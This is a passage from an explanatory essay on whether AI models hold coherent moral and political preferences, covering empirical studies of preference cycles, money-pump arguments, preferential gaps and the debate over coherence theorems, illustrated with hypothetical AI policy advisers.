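Size mattered less than reasoning. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized one beat the largest with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. These results are evidence, though not decisive, against the claim that coherence grows with scale, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Reasoning doesn't reliably help either, since it made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

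A single small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, which is harsh given that most of the models' choices did move broadly in the right direction. But a model passes even if its choices don't change at all as the outcome improves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its results showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models choosing by which value ranks higher, regardless of how much of it is at stake, as an agent with lexical priority would.

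A failure doesn't always indicate a cycle either. Suppose an AI follows the cautious rule and so has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+. If a test forces it to choose, it might pick B over A and then A over B+. Its choices would look circular, although its only preference is for B+ over B. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models mostly chose decisively rather than splitting close to fifty-fifty. That makes random picking unlikely, but an AI could also have a habit of picking the same option when it has no preference.

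Pass rates varied widely by subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the texts they learned from. If so, a model would probably be least coherent on the parts of a doctrine that people argue about most, and training on a large body of consistent official text might reduce the problem. Political subjects aren't always among the worst, though. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's pass rate on global politics from 58% to 86%.

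### How averaging can create a ranking

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for cycles. The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others, and asked which violation was worse. Each model judged six sets of stories of differing severity, in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in all. The researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer, so they didn't need to ask the same question repeatedly.

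A single ranking of the principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets when a model had to favour the higher-ranked side at least half the time. When Wasson and colleagues raised the requirement to 90%, only 8 sets still fitted, 6 of them from one model, GPT-5.2. They also tested the looser idea that a model switches between several consistent rankings, but this explained only 13 sets.

Reversing the order of the two stories also changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok, for example, ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. No principle in a doctrine could justify a change like that, although people are also sensitive to the order of options.

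When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its twelve sets, clear and very similar rankings emerged for four of the five models. For three of the models, the averaged ranking didn't match any individual set. A made-up example with the three industrial policies shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that an AI chooses the first policy in a pair.

| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
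|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over D | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over D | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the AI usually chooses A over B, B over D, and D over A. In the second, it usually chooses B over A, A over D, and D over B. Both patterns are cycles, but the averages rank A above B, B above D, and A above D. An official who saw only the averages would conclude that the AI ranks growth policies first, but it doesn't do so in either set.

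Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning and took the first word of each answer as the model's choice. Given Ajayi and colleagues' results, the same models might have done better with reasoning.

### Mixed positions across political issues

Averages can also mislead in politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's moderate average often concealed strong positions that cancelled out, whereas earlier studies had often called language models moderate or slightly left-leaning. The study had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, judge Supreme Court cases, and answer 46 survey questions in eight issue areas. It compared the results with the records of real legislators and judges and with voters' answers. A model could stand to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right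 of committed Republicans on the next. Most models were about as mixed as the median voter.

This is a weaker kind of inconsistency than a cycle. Someone who wants both high taxes and strict border controls may fit neither American party but can still rank policies coherently. The weaker kind still matters for a doctrine, because a model could support the market line on state-owned companies and the class-struggle line on wages, and on average look like a faithful centrist.

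Aldahoul and colleagues also explain why models' political views might stay inconsistent. People feel some pressure to reconcile their views, from discomfort at contradicting themselves, loyalty to a party, and concern for their reputation. Language models face none of these pressures. Any consistency they show is a by-product of their training data and of developers' efforts to make answers sound reasonable. Ordinary training may therefore do very little to make a model's political views coherent.

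### What a direct test would involve

None of these studies asked a model to trade off market growth against class aims, or non-interference against a shared future, and then checked whether its choices were consistent. Researchers could test this by describing policies A, B and D and asking the model to choose within each of the three pairs, once as a question about investment and once as a question about labour. Using both Chinese and English and both orders of presentation, they would need only 24 prompts.

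The answers would help identify which rule the model had learned. If growth had lexical priority, the model would choose A over B and B over D in every version, even if B's effect on workers improved. Under the framing rule, its choices would change with the kind of question. Under a weighted compromise, the model would switch from A to B at some point as researchers gradually improved B, and then keep choosing it. A preferential gap would be the hardest to detect, since a forced choice hides it. The researchers would have to let the model decline to choose, and then see whether it still declined after a slight improvement to B.

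The results might differ for the most capable systems. The newest models in Ajayi and colleagues' study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. The tests also used short, separate questions and, unlike some other experiments, none let a model revise its own values. An AI agent that spends days on a task makes many choices and may remember the earlier ones. It could notice that it had recommended A over B in the morning and D over A in the afternoon, while a model that answers each question afresh could not.

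## How a cycle of preferences can be exploited

An AI can lose money when its preferences among the three industrial policies form a cycle. To promote market growth, the AI prefers the private-led policy A to the mixed policy B, and B to the state-led policy D, but its class aims lead it to prefer D to A. Suppose A is in force, the AI has a budget of 100, and each change of policy costs 1.

| Step | Change | Reason for the change | Budget left |
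|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A in force | | 100 |
| 1 | A to D | Class aims rise from 0 to 10 | 99 |
| 2 | D to B | Market growth rises from 1 to 6 | 98 |
| 3 | B to A | Market growth rises from 6 to 10 | 97 |

The AI is back at A with 97 units. It could have spent the missing 3 on growth or on workers, so it has lost something by the standards of both commitments. Its preferences also give it no reason to stop. If they stayed the same as the money ran down, it would complete the cycle 33 times and then spend its last unit on moving to D again.

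In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending money pumps as a test of rationality, Gustafsson (2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper and the name to 1965. In the example, a university dean offers a candidate three contracts. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank lowers the pay only a little. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original contract and $60 less.

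The candidate follows a fixed rule, however the dean frames the offers, of going by rank unless the difference in pay is large. An AI could easily learn a similar rule from a doctrine, such as to pursue growth unless workers would lose too much. Suppose "too much" means more than 6 points on class aims. A is 6 points worse than B for workers, so the AI goes by growth and prefers A. B is 4 points worse than D, so it goes by growth again and prefers B. But A is 10 points worse than D, so it goes by class aims and prefers D. This is the same cycle as before, without any change of framing.

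Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, shows that a priority rule can produce cycles whenever it ignores small differences in the aim that comes first. Strict lexical priority avoids these cycles only because it counts every difference. In one of his examples, each person who cuts across a lawn saves time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile, but after enough crossings the lawn looks so bad that no crossings at all would have been better. Similarly, an AI might approve a long run of small privatizations, each tolerable for workers, and then want to reverse them all.

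### Who could run the pump

Philosophers usually describe the exploiter as a trader, but an AI that holds a doctrine is more likely to be exploited by a petitioner who gains something from each change, such as a consulting firm that reorganizes industries for a fee. If the AI follows the framing rule, the firm could exploit it without lying, by first asking what A is doing to workers and then presenting the next two changes as questions about investment. If the AI follows the rule with a threshold, the firm would need to control only which two policies the AI compares at each step, not how they are framed.

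A pump can also work on a group whose members are each consistent. Rabinowicz describes a couple who share their assets but make spending decisions separately. A trader can lead them in a circle by making each offer to whichever partner prefers it. Something similar could happen if one copy of an AI advised a labour bureau, another advised an investment bureau, and the bureaus shared a budget. The labour copy ranks the policies D, B, A from best to worst, so it approves the move from A to D. The investment copy ranks them A, B, D, so it approves the moves from D to B and from B to A. These three moves reduce the budget to 97, although neither copy's preferences are cyclic. Making each copy coherent wouldn't prevent this unless the copies also coordinated.

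A rival state could gain from the waste itself, without collecting any payment. It could publicize bad conditions in private factories, wait for the AI to recommend state control, and then spread reports of falling investment. A rival might also know things the AI doesn't. Gustafsson excludes exploiters of that kind, because being exploited by someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. So a loss to a better-informed rival wouldn't show that the AI's preferences were circular.

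A cycle of preferences can cause losses even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats an example from Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) makes the same point with an ice-cream seller who could be a kindly old man trying to give customers the flavours they want. Similarly, a government that nationalizes an industry and then privatizes it again pays for lawyers, compensation and new managers, even if nobody set out to exploit it.

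How much an AI would lose depends on how often it could change policy and how much it gave up each time. An AI that reviewed industrial policy once a decade would lose little. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on cycles being likely to have bad effects. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, since rationality shouldn't be a matter of luck. That is a reasonable standard for a theory of rationality, but we can't infer much from it about how strongly the prospect of loss would push a real system to change.

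### Seeing the trades coming

The pump above works on an agent that treats each choice as its last. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that an agent who could foresee the later offers might refuse to trade. If the AI knew about all three offers in advance, it could turn down the first and keep A with its budget of 100.

Philosophers make the objection precise with *backward induction*, in which an agent predicts what it would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to make the choice before it, and works back to the first. At the third offer, the AI would have B and 98, and would pay to return to A. It would therefore end up with A and 97 if it accepted the second offer, or D and 99 if it refused. It prefers D to A, so it would refuse. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to D and 99, and refusing leads to A and 100. The AI again prefers D, so it accepts one trade and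 stops. It has paid 1 for a policy it prefers to the one it had, and nobody has exploited it.

Foresight protects the budget here, but it makes the final policy depend on which policy was in force at the start. If B had been in force and the offers had followed the same cycle, the AI would have moved to A and stopped. If D had been in force, it would have moved to B. Three provinces using the same AI and the same doctrine could therefore settle on three different policies.

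### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz found a way round the objection by making the exploiter persistent. There are still three rounds, but if the AI refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. The outcome depends only on how many offers the AI accepts:

- none: A with 100
- one: D with 99
- two: B with 98
- three: A with 97

In the last round the AI accepts any offer, because it always prefers the next policy in the circle. Knowing this, it also accepts in the second round, because refusing would mean ending one step earlier in the circle. Accepting in the first round leads to A with 97, and refusing leads to B with 98. The AI prefers A to B, so it accepts all three offers even though it knows what they will cost.

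In this version, to predict what would happen after a refusal, the AI has to assume that it would choose rationally in later rounds. But by the same reasoning, the refusal would have been a mistake, and an agent that has made one mistake may have reason to expect another. If the AI thought that it might choose badly later, the prediction could fail, and the pump could fail as a result.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that avoids this weakness. The exploiter asks for payment first and stops dealing as soon as the AI accepts any offer.

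| Offer | If the AI accepts | If the AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A and pays 1 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Moves to B for free | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Moves to D for free | Keeps A for free |

At the third offer the AI would take D, because it prefers D to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and D later, and the AI would take B. So the first offer is a choice between A with 99 and B with 100. The AI prefers A with 99, so it pays 1 to keep a policy that it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

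The proof requires the AI to trust its own judgment only at points it could reach without making a mistake. If refusing the first offer were rational, the AI would still trust itself at the second. If refusing the second were also rational, it would expect to take D at the third. But it prefers B to D, so it should take B at the second offer. Since it prefers A with 99 to B with 100, it should therefore accept the first offer, which contradicts the assumption that refusing it was rational.

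Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a much longer series, in which each offer costs one cent less than the one before and the agent pays over a million dollars at the first offer. If the AI had a budget of 100 and faced 99 offers, each costing 1 less than the last, it would pay 99 at the first. This requires its preferences to stay the same however little money remains, which is hard to believe of a government that has other things to pay for. The short version requires only that the AI would pay more than 1 to have A instead of B.

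The pumps also depend on the agent's preferences staying fixed while it considers the whole series. That is doubtful for an AI whose cycle comes from framing, because it may lose the cycle once it sees a labour question and two investment questions side by side, with both commitments in view. An AI that follows the rule with a threshold keeps its cycle, because the rule gives the same three preferences however much the AI knows. A fixed rule that sounds moderate could therefore leave an AI more exposed to these pumps than a tendency to be swayed by wording would.

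Dougherty's pump doesn't use backward induction. If three provinces start under policies A, D and B, a petitioner can propose moving the first to D, the second to B and the third to A, at a cost of 1 each. The AI prefers each change whatever happens in the other two provinces, so it doesn't have to predict its later choices. At the end the country still has one province under each policy, but the budget is down to 97.

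But this works only if the AI doesn't care which province has which policy, and if its preference about one province doesn't depend on the others. A planner who wanted a balance across the country might not meet these conditions. Dougherty accepts this limit and also assumes that accepting one change doesn't affect later decisions. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think that assumption is hard to defend, since a choice now could make an agent less rational later.

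### Making a plan and keeping to it

In all the pumps that rely on backward induction, the agent judges each offer only by what it can still get, ignoring what it has already given up and anything it decided earlier. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed an alternative, *resolute choice*, in which an agent considers every outcome it could reach, adopts a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and keeps to the plan even when it would otherwise choose differently. In the pump where payment comes first, a resolute AI could plan to refuse all three offers and would keep both A and its 100.

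The AI may struggle to choose a plan in the first place, because for each policy there is another that it prefers. Rabinowicz points out that an agent might still find one or more of the three policies acceptable when it considers them all together. If it finds none acceptable, it has no plan to follow resolutely.

To keep to the plan, the AI must refuse D at the third offer, even though D is free and it prefers D to A. Gustafsson considers six explanations of why a resolute agent would refuse, and he rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument.

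The AI might act against its preference. Gustafsson considers that irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. Or it might revise its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer prefers D to A. That would stop the pump, but Gustafsson regards it as conceding the argument, since the AI must abandon the cycle to protect itself.

The AI might instead make itself unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option missing from the original problem, and that the AI would prefer not to bind itself if doing so had serious enough drawbacks. This seems right as a point about the argument's logic, but in practice software may well have the option. Developers could build an AI that couldn't change an industrial policy within five years of setting it, so an exploiter would have to wait.

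The AI could also care about sticking to its plans. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to value this for its own sake, because having made a decision is no reason to stick to it once the original reasons have gone. But governments often have a forward-looking reason to keep a policy, since investors and unions that have seen one reversed are less likely to trust the next. An AI that took this into account might prefer staying with A to switching to D, even though it would choose D if starting afresh. Its preferences among the options it actually faces would then not form a cycle.

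Resolute choice can therefore remove the conflict or only prevent the loss of money, depending on how the AI stays resolute. If it locks in a policy or acts against its preference, it saves the money, but its class aims still favour D. The conflict will return when the plan expires or when a case comes up that the plan doesn't cover. If the AI revises its preferences, it removes the conflict for at least as long as the revision lasts.

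Remembering the past isn't enough. Suppose an AI without foresight follows a rule never to return to a policy it has abandoned. It starts with A, pays to move to D, pays again to move to B, and then refuses to go back to A. It never completes the cycle, but it ends up with B and a budget of 98, when it began with A, which it prefers to B, and a budget of 100.

Rabinowicz sees resolute choice as a useful kind of self-control that rationality doesn't require. The couple can lose money together even though each of them chooses sensibly, and he thinks one agent can lose money over time in the same way. He therefore doubts that being open to exploitation proves a cycle is irrational. Preferences should also be judged by the reasons behind them, and an agent that compares options in several respects may have good reasons for each part of a cycle. A party could take the same view of its doctrine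 and accept some waste in order to honour both commitments. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines whether a capable AI would accept that waste.

### Which preference has to go

To be safe from these pumps without relying on a plan or a lock, the AI has to stop acting on at least one of its three preferences, but the argument doesn't determine which one. Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that three options have at least six consistent orderings, and that any of them would prevent an agent from paying to go in circles. For the industrial policies, three of these orderings require the AI to give up only one preference.

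| Preference given up | Commitment behind it | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| D over A | Class aims | A, B, D |
| A over B | Market growth | B, D, A |
| B over D | Market growth | D, A, B |

Each policy comes first in one of the three orderings that give up only one preference. The other three orderings give up two preferences each, and they include D, B, A, the ranking by class aims alone. All six would protect the budget equally well, so an AI that wanted only to stop losing money would have no reason to choose a market-led ranking over a state-led one.

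## Why a preferential gap may survive, and what the coherence theorems prove

An AI with a gap in its preferences can also end up worse off by its own standards, but its preferences don't force it to. Suppose an AI advises a government on a health treaty that would let foreign inspectors into the country during an epidemic. It gives each option illustrative scores from 0 to 10 for sovereignty and internationalism. Under the cautious rule, it prefers one option to another only when the first scores higher on both.

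| Option | Sovereignty | Internationalism |
|---|---|---|
| S: stay outside the treaty | 9 | 3 |
| T: join the treaty | 4 | 8 |
| S−: stay outside on worse terms | 8 | 2 |

The AI has no preference between S and T, because each is better on one commitment. For the same reason, it has none between T and S−. But it prefers S to S−, which is worse on both commitments. If the country starts outside the treaty, the AI may recommend joining, since it doesn't consider T worse than S. A few years later it may recommend leaving, since it doesn't consider S− worse than T. The country is then outside again, but a point worse off on each commitment, because its partners trust it less and it still has some obligations from its time as a member.

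An AI that tossed a coin whenever it had no preference would lose this way one time in four. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls such a series of offers *non-forcing*, because the agent could refuse at some step without going against any preference. He adds that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may only end up swapping T for S. In the cycle of industrial policies, by contrast, the AI preferred every change to keeping things as they were.

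A capable AI might still fill the gap to remove the risk. Many writers on AI safety have expected this because of results they call coherence theorems.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best known of these results comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options with known probabilities, such as a 70% chance of S and a 30% chance of T. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 100%. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

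- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference between them. An agent that prefers S to S− also prefers a coin toss between S and T to a coin toss between S− and T.
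- *Continuity*: tiny changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

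Σ L(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) × u(o)

Here L(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L, and each sum runs over all the outcomes, so the agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. Conversely, an agent that violates any axiom can't be maximizing expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The treaty AI violates completeness. If S and T had equal utility, the AI would have to prefer T to S−, and it doesn't. An AI that gave sovereignty lexical priority would violate continuity instead. It would give up T for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of S and otherwise a botched treaty that scores 4 on sovereignty and 2 on internationalism, because the gamble has a slightly higher average score for sovereignty.

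*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the theorem as one reason to expect agents to maximize utility. The theorem gives no reason to satisfy its axioms, so Levine points to competition, which may eliminate agents that others can lead around a cycle of preferences. That is a reason to avoid cycles, but the treaty AI's preferences don't contain one.

### What the cited theorems leave out

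Many AI safety writers have relied on a stronger claim, found in *Coherence theorems*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. The claim is that if no consistent ordering fits an agent's behaviour, then "the agent must be executing dominated strategies". A strategy is *dominated* if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Staying at S dominates joining the treaty and then leaving for S−.

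The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people usually cite for this claim proves it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Agents that satisfy the four axioms maximize expected utility | Doesn't mention losses |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms | Don't mention losses |
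| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

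The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects dominated strategies to utility. But it applies only to agents that already have a full ranking of outcomes, so it can't show that the treaty AI needs one. Thornley traces the wider claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which treats preferences without cycles as if they had to form a full ranking.

Money-pump arguments connect incomplete preferences to losses, but they aren't theorems in this sense, because they depend on debatable premises about how agents choose. One critic commented on *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems are plainly about a kind of coherence, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. The critic also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The first objection is mostly about what to call the theorems. The request for an example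 is fair, and answering it requires showing how such a system could avoid losses.

A simpler defence of completeness is that "people, in the end, make choices". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) presents this defence, then lists several economists who reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. One of them, Robert Aumann, considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms, according to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). The treaty AI has to recommend something, but it can do so even if it has a preferential gap, so recommending T doesn't show that it prefers T or is indifferent.

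### A rule that prevents the loss

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the AI recommends joining the treaty, it turns down S. When S− comes up later, the AI rejects it because it is worse than S, and stays in the treaty. The AI doesn't prefer S− to T, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it follows this rule.

This holds generally for an agent that knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against a preference only by excluding Y when it prefers Y to Z. The rule excludes Y only if Y is worse than X. But then Z, which is worse than Y, is also worse than X. Since both Y and Z are worse than X, an agent that looked ahead would have chosen X.

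The same rule would also stop the AI from going round the cycle of industrial policies, but it can make the AI reject a policy it prefers to its current one. For example, the AI starts with the private-led policy A and moves to the state-led policy D, turning down A. It is then offered the mixed policy B. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A, so the AI must stay with D even though it prefers B to D. The argument that protects the treaty AI doesn't apply here because this AI's preferences aren't transitive.

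The rule needs memory, so it wouldn't help a model that answers each question without access to its earlier choices. It also needs an exception for surprises, because if the treaty collapsed and left only S− and something even worse, the rule would forbid both. Thornley argues that a loss of this kind comes from ignorance about future offers and needn't mean that the agent's preferences are defective.

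In 2023, Sami Petersen proved more general results, starting from the choice rule that Richard Bradley calls Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule first discards every option that is worse than another available one, then any option it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded. Bradley proved that this always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. The rule leaves the treaty AI with S and T, but leaves the AI with the cycle with nothing, because each of its three policies is worse than another.

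Petersen applied the rule to whole plans, and added that the agent must not follow a plan if it had a better one earlier. If the agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent and it knows its future options, it then never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The result extends to uncertain events, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same and it knows which situations might arise. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without a full ranking of its options.

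### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson thinks rationality requires completeness, and he describes a series of offers that he believes would force a loss. He first argues that the treaty AI makes a mistake by giving up S when it might later accept S−. If it trades S for T and then T for S−, it has clearly acted irrationally. The mistake can't be the second trade, because S is no longer available by then and S− is no worse than T, so it must be the first. Whether the first trade is rational can't depend on what the AI does later, so it is a mistake even if the AI never accepts S−. A rational agent therefore shouldn't risk getting a worse version of an option it could have for certain unless it might get something better.

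In the next series of offers, this caution works against the AI. The offers include T−, joining on worse terms (3 for sovereignty, 7 for internationalism), and S−−, staying outside on even worse terms than S− (7 for sovereignty, 1 for internationalism).

| Offer | If the AI accepts | If the AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets S− | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Gets S−− | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Gets T | Goes on to offer 4 |
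| 4 | Gets T− | Keeps S |

At the fourth offer, the AI might choose either S or T−. Refusing the third offer therefore risks T−, which is worse than T, with no chance of anything it prefers to T. A cautious AI would accept T. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between S−− and T, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks S−−, which is worse than S−, with no chance of anything it prefers to S−. So it accepts S− at the first offer, although it could have kept S by refusing all four.

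Thornley's rule blocks this too. An AI that had turned down T would not accept T−, so it could refuse every offer and be sure of keeping S. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent sticks to a plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. He accepts that this policy would defeat his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does, because T is gone by the fourth offer and the AI no longer has any reason to care that T− is worse than T.

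This is a serious point about rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction of what the AI will do. Even if the AI can rationally accept T−, nothing makes it do so, and developers could train it to follow the rule.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends a policy of this kind using a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden. There are two boxes, one with a ticket for a safari and the other with a ticket for a diving holiday. On Monday you put $50 into one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one. If you can't compare the holidays, and adding $50 to one doesn't make you prefer it, your preferences on Tuesday allow you to take the box without the money. But that seems foolish, because you could have put the money in that box.

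Seamus Bradley concludes that your preferences exclude some options but don't settle how to pick among the rest. Since you have to pick somehow, you may as well pick in a way that fits your earlier choices. Regular exercise is similar, in that no single day matters much but the habit has benefits. Other philosophers object that past choices are irrelevant to what is rational now. Bradley replies that the habit of fitting earlier choices only breaks deadlocks and never overrides a preference. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, also find that cases built on slight improvements need not reveal a problem for rational choice.

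Gustafsson also points out that two options an agent hasn't yet compared don't necessarily form a preferential gap, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. An AI might have no ready view about S and T but rank them firmly as soon as someone asks, in which case the AI would have no gap even though the doctrine does.

### Whether the two commitments would strike a bargain

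The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with preferential gaps would be better off filling them. They model such an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with a full ranking of the options and a veto. The treaty AI would have one subagent for sovereignty and one for internationalism, and it would change a policy only if neither objected.

Suppose the country can join the health treaty and can also leave an international court. The numbers below are made up and measure changes from the present situation.

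| Plan | Sovereignty | Internationalism |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Join the treaty only | −1 | +5 |
| Leave the court only | +5 | −1 |
| Do both | +4 | +4 |

If the committee votes on each change separately, one member vetoes joining the treaty, the other vetoes leaving the court, and nothing happens. A contract to make both changes would benefit both members. They could gain even if only one opportunity would arise, as long as they didn't know which. With equal chances, a promise to accept either one is worth an average of +2 to each member. A committee that made many such deals would benefit from agreeing on a fixed exchange rate between the two commitments. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi links such agreements to fixed weights, which would give the AI a full ranking.

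Petersen replies that a single agent with gaps isn't a committee, and that an agent following the planning rule has no predictably better course of action that it would need a contract to secure. In the example, an AI that compares whole plans already prefers doing both to changing nothing, so it doesn't need a contract. That rules out one of the four plans, but the AI still has no preference between doing both and only joining the treaty, or between doing both and only leaving the court.

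Critics answer that such an agent is safe only because it already acts as a bargaining committee would. They have a point, since each of the three remaining plans is best under some fixed weights. Joining only is best if sovereignty has less than a sixth of the total weight, leaving only is best if it has more than five sixths, and doing both is best in between. So the bargaining argument gives good reason to think the AI will choose one of these plans over doing nothing, but it barely constrains the exchange rate.

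The disagreement also depends on what an AI does when it has no preference. Wentworth takes a gap to mean that the agent won't trade in either direction, whereas Petersen takes it to mean that the agent may choose either option. An official might well want the first kind of AI, which leaves a policy unchanged whenever the doctrine's commitments conflict. That AI would miss the most bargains, so it could also gain the most by filling its gaps.

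### Whether past choices would complete the ranking

Thornley's rule could make an AI act as if it had a full ranking. Suppose the AI turns down T and stays outside the treaty. Every few years the other countries invite it again, on slightly worse terms each time. The rule forbids the AI from accepting, because each offer is worse than the T it turned down, so the country stays outside for good. An observer would think the AI puts sovereignty first. If the AI had happened to join at the start, it would have refused every later exit on terms worse than S and looked like an internationalist. A commenter on *Let’s look for coherence theorems* describes the same problem with someone who turns down a first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and never marries.

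Petersen calls this *trammelling* and proved some limits on it. If no new outcomes appear, the AI's choices stay as open as they were at the start. If unforeseen outcomes appear, some trammelling can occur, but two options stay open if the AI has no preference between them and prefers nothing else to either. S and T therefore stay open, while S− and the worse invitations don't.

Petersen also gives a minimum number of options that stay open, assuming that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. A doctrine with two commitments easily breaks this assumption. A failed treaty that scored 3 on sovereignty and 1 on internationalism would be worse than both S and T, so the AI could compare it with each but still couldn't compare S with T.

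Wentworth objects that Petersen's agent completes its preferences when it first chooses a plan, and then behaves like an agent with a full ranking. Petersen replies that no full ranking predicts what the agent would do in other situations. Offered S, S− and T, it might choose either S or T. A full ranking can allow for that only by treating S and T as exactly equal, but it would then wrongly rule out S if the treaty, T, were slightly improved.

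Petersen seems right that the agent hasn't acquired a full ranking. But a government may use only one AI, with one history, so the AI's first arbitrary choice could shape treaty policy for decades. An observer could predict that the AI would keep refusing worse invitations, but not whether it would join at the start.

### What gaps cost under uncertainty

Gaps also cause difficulties when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the government could become a partial member, M, scoring 6 for sovereignty and 5 for internationalism. The AI prefers neither S nor T to M, because M beats each of them on one commitment. But a coin toss between S and T has average scores of 6.5 and 5.5, both higher than M's. If the AI judges gambles by their average scores, it prefers the coin toss to M, even though it prefers neither possible result to M.

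An agent that ranked all its options and maximized expected utility could never be in this position. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that the problem is general. Negative Dominance is the principle that an agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. If an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with independence, so the agent has to give up one of them.

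Another puzzle arises when an AI doesn't know which option has been improved. An official might randomly put S in one envelope and T in the other, then add a small benefit to the left one. Both envelopes are equally likely to contain S or T, but the left one also has the benefit, so there is a strong case for taking it. Yet whichever way the envelopes were filled, the AI wouldn't prefer the contents of the left one to those of the right. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that it should prefer the left envelope anyway.

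An AI that reflected on its own preferences might find it strange to prefer deciding sovereignty by coin toss to accepting a reasonable compromise. It might want a full ranking for that reason, even though none of this involves an exploiter or a certain loss.

### Later attempts at a coherence theorem

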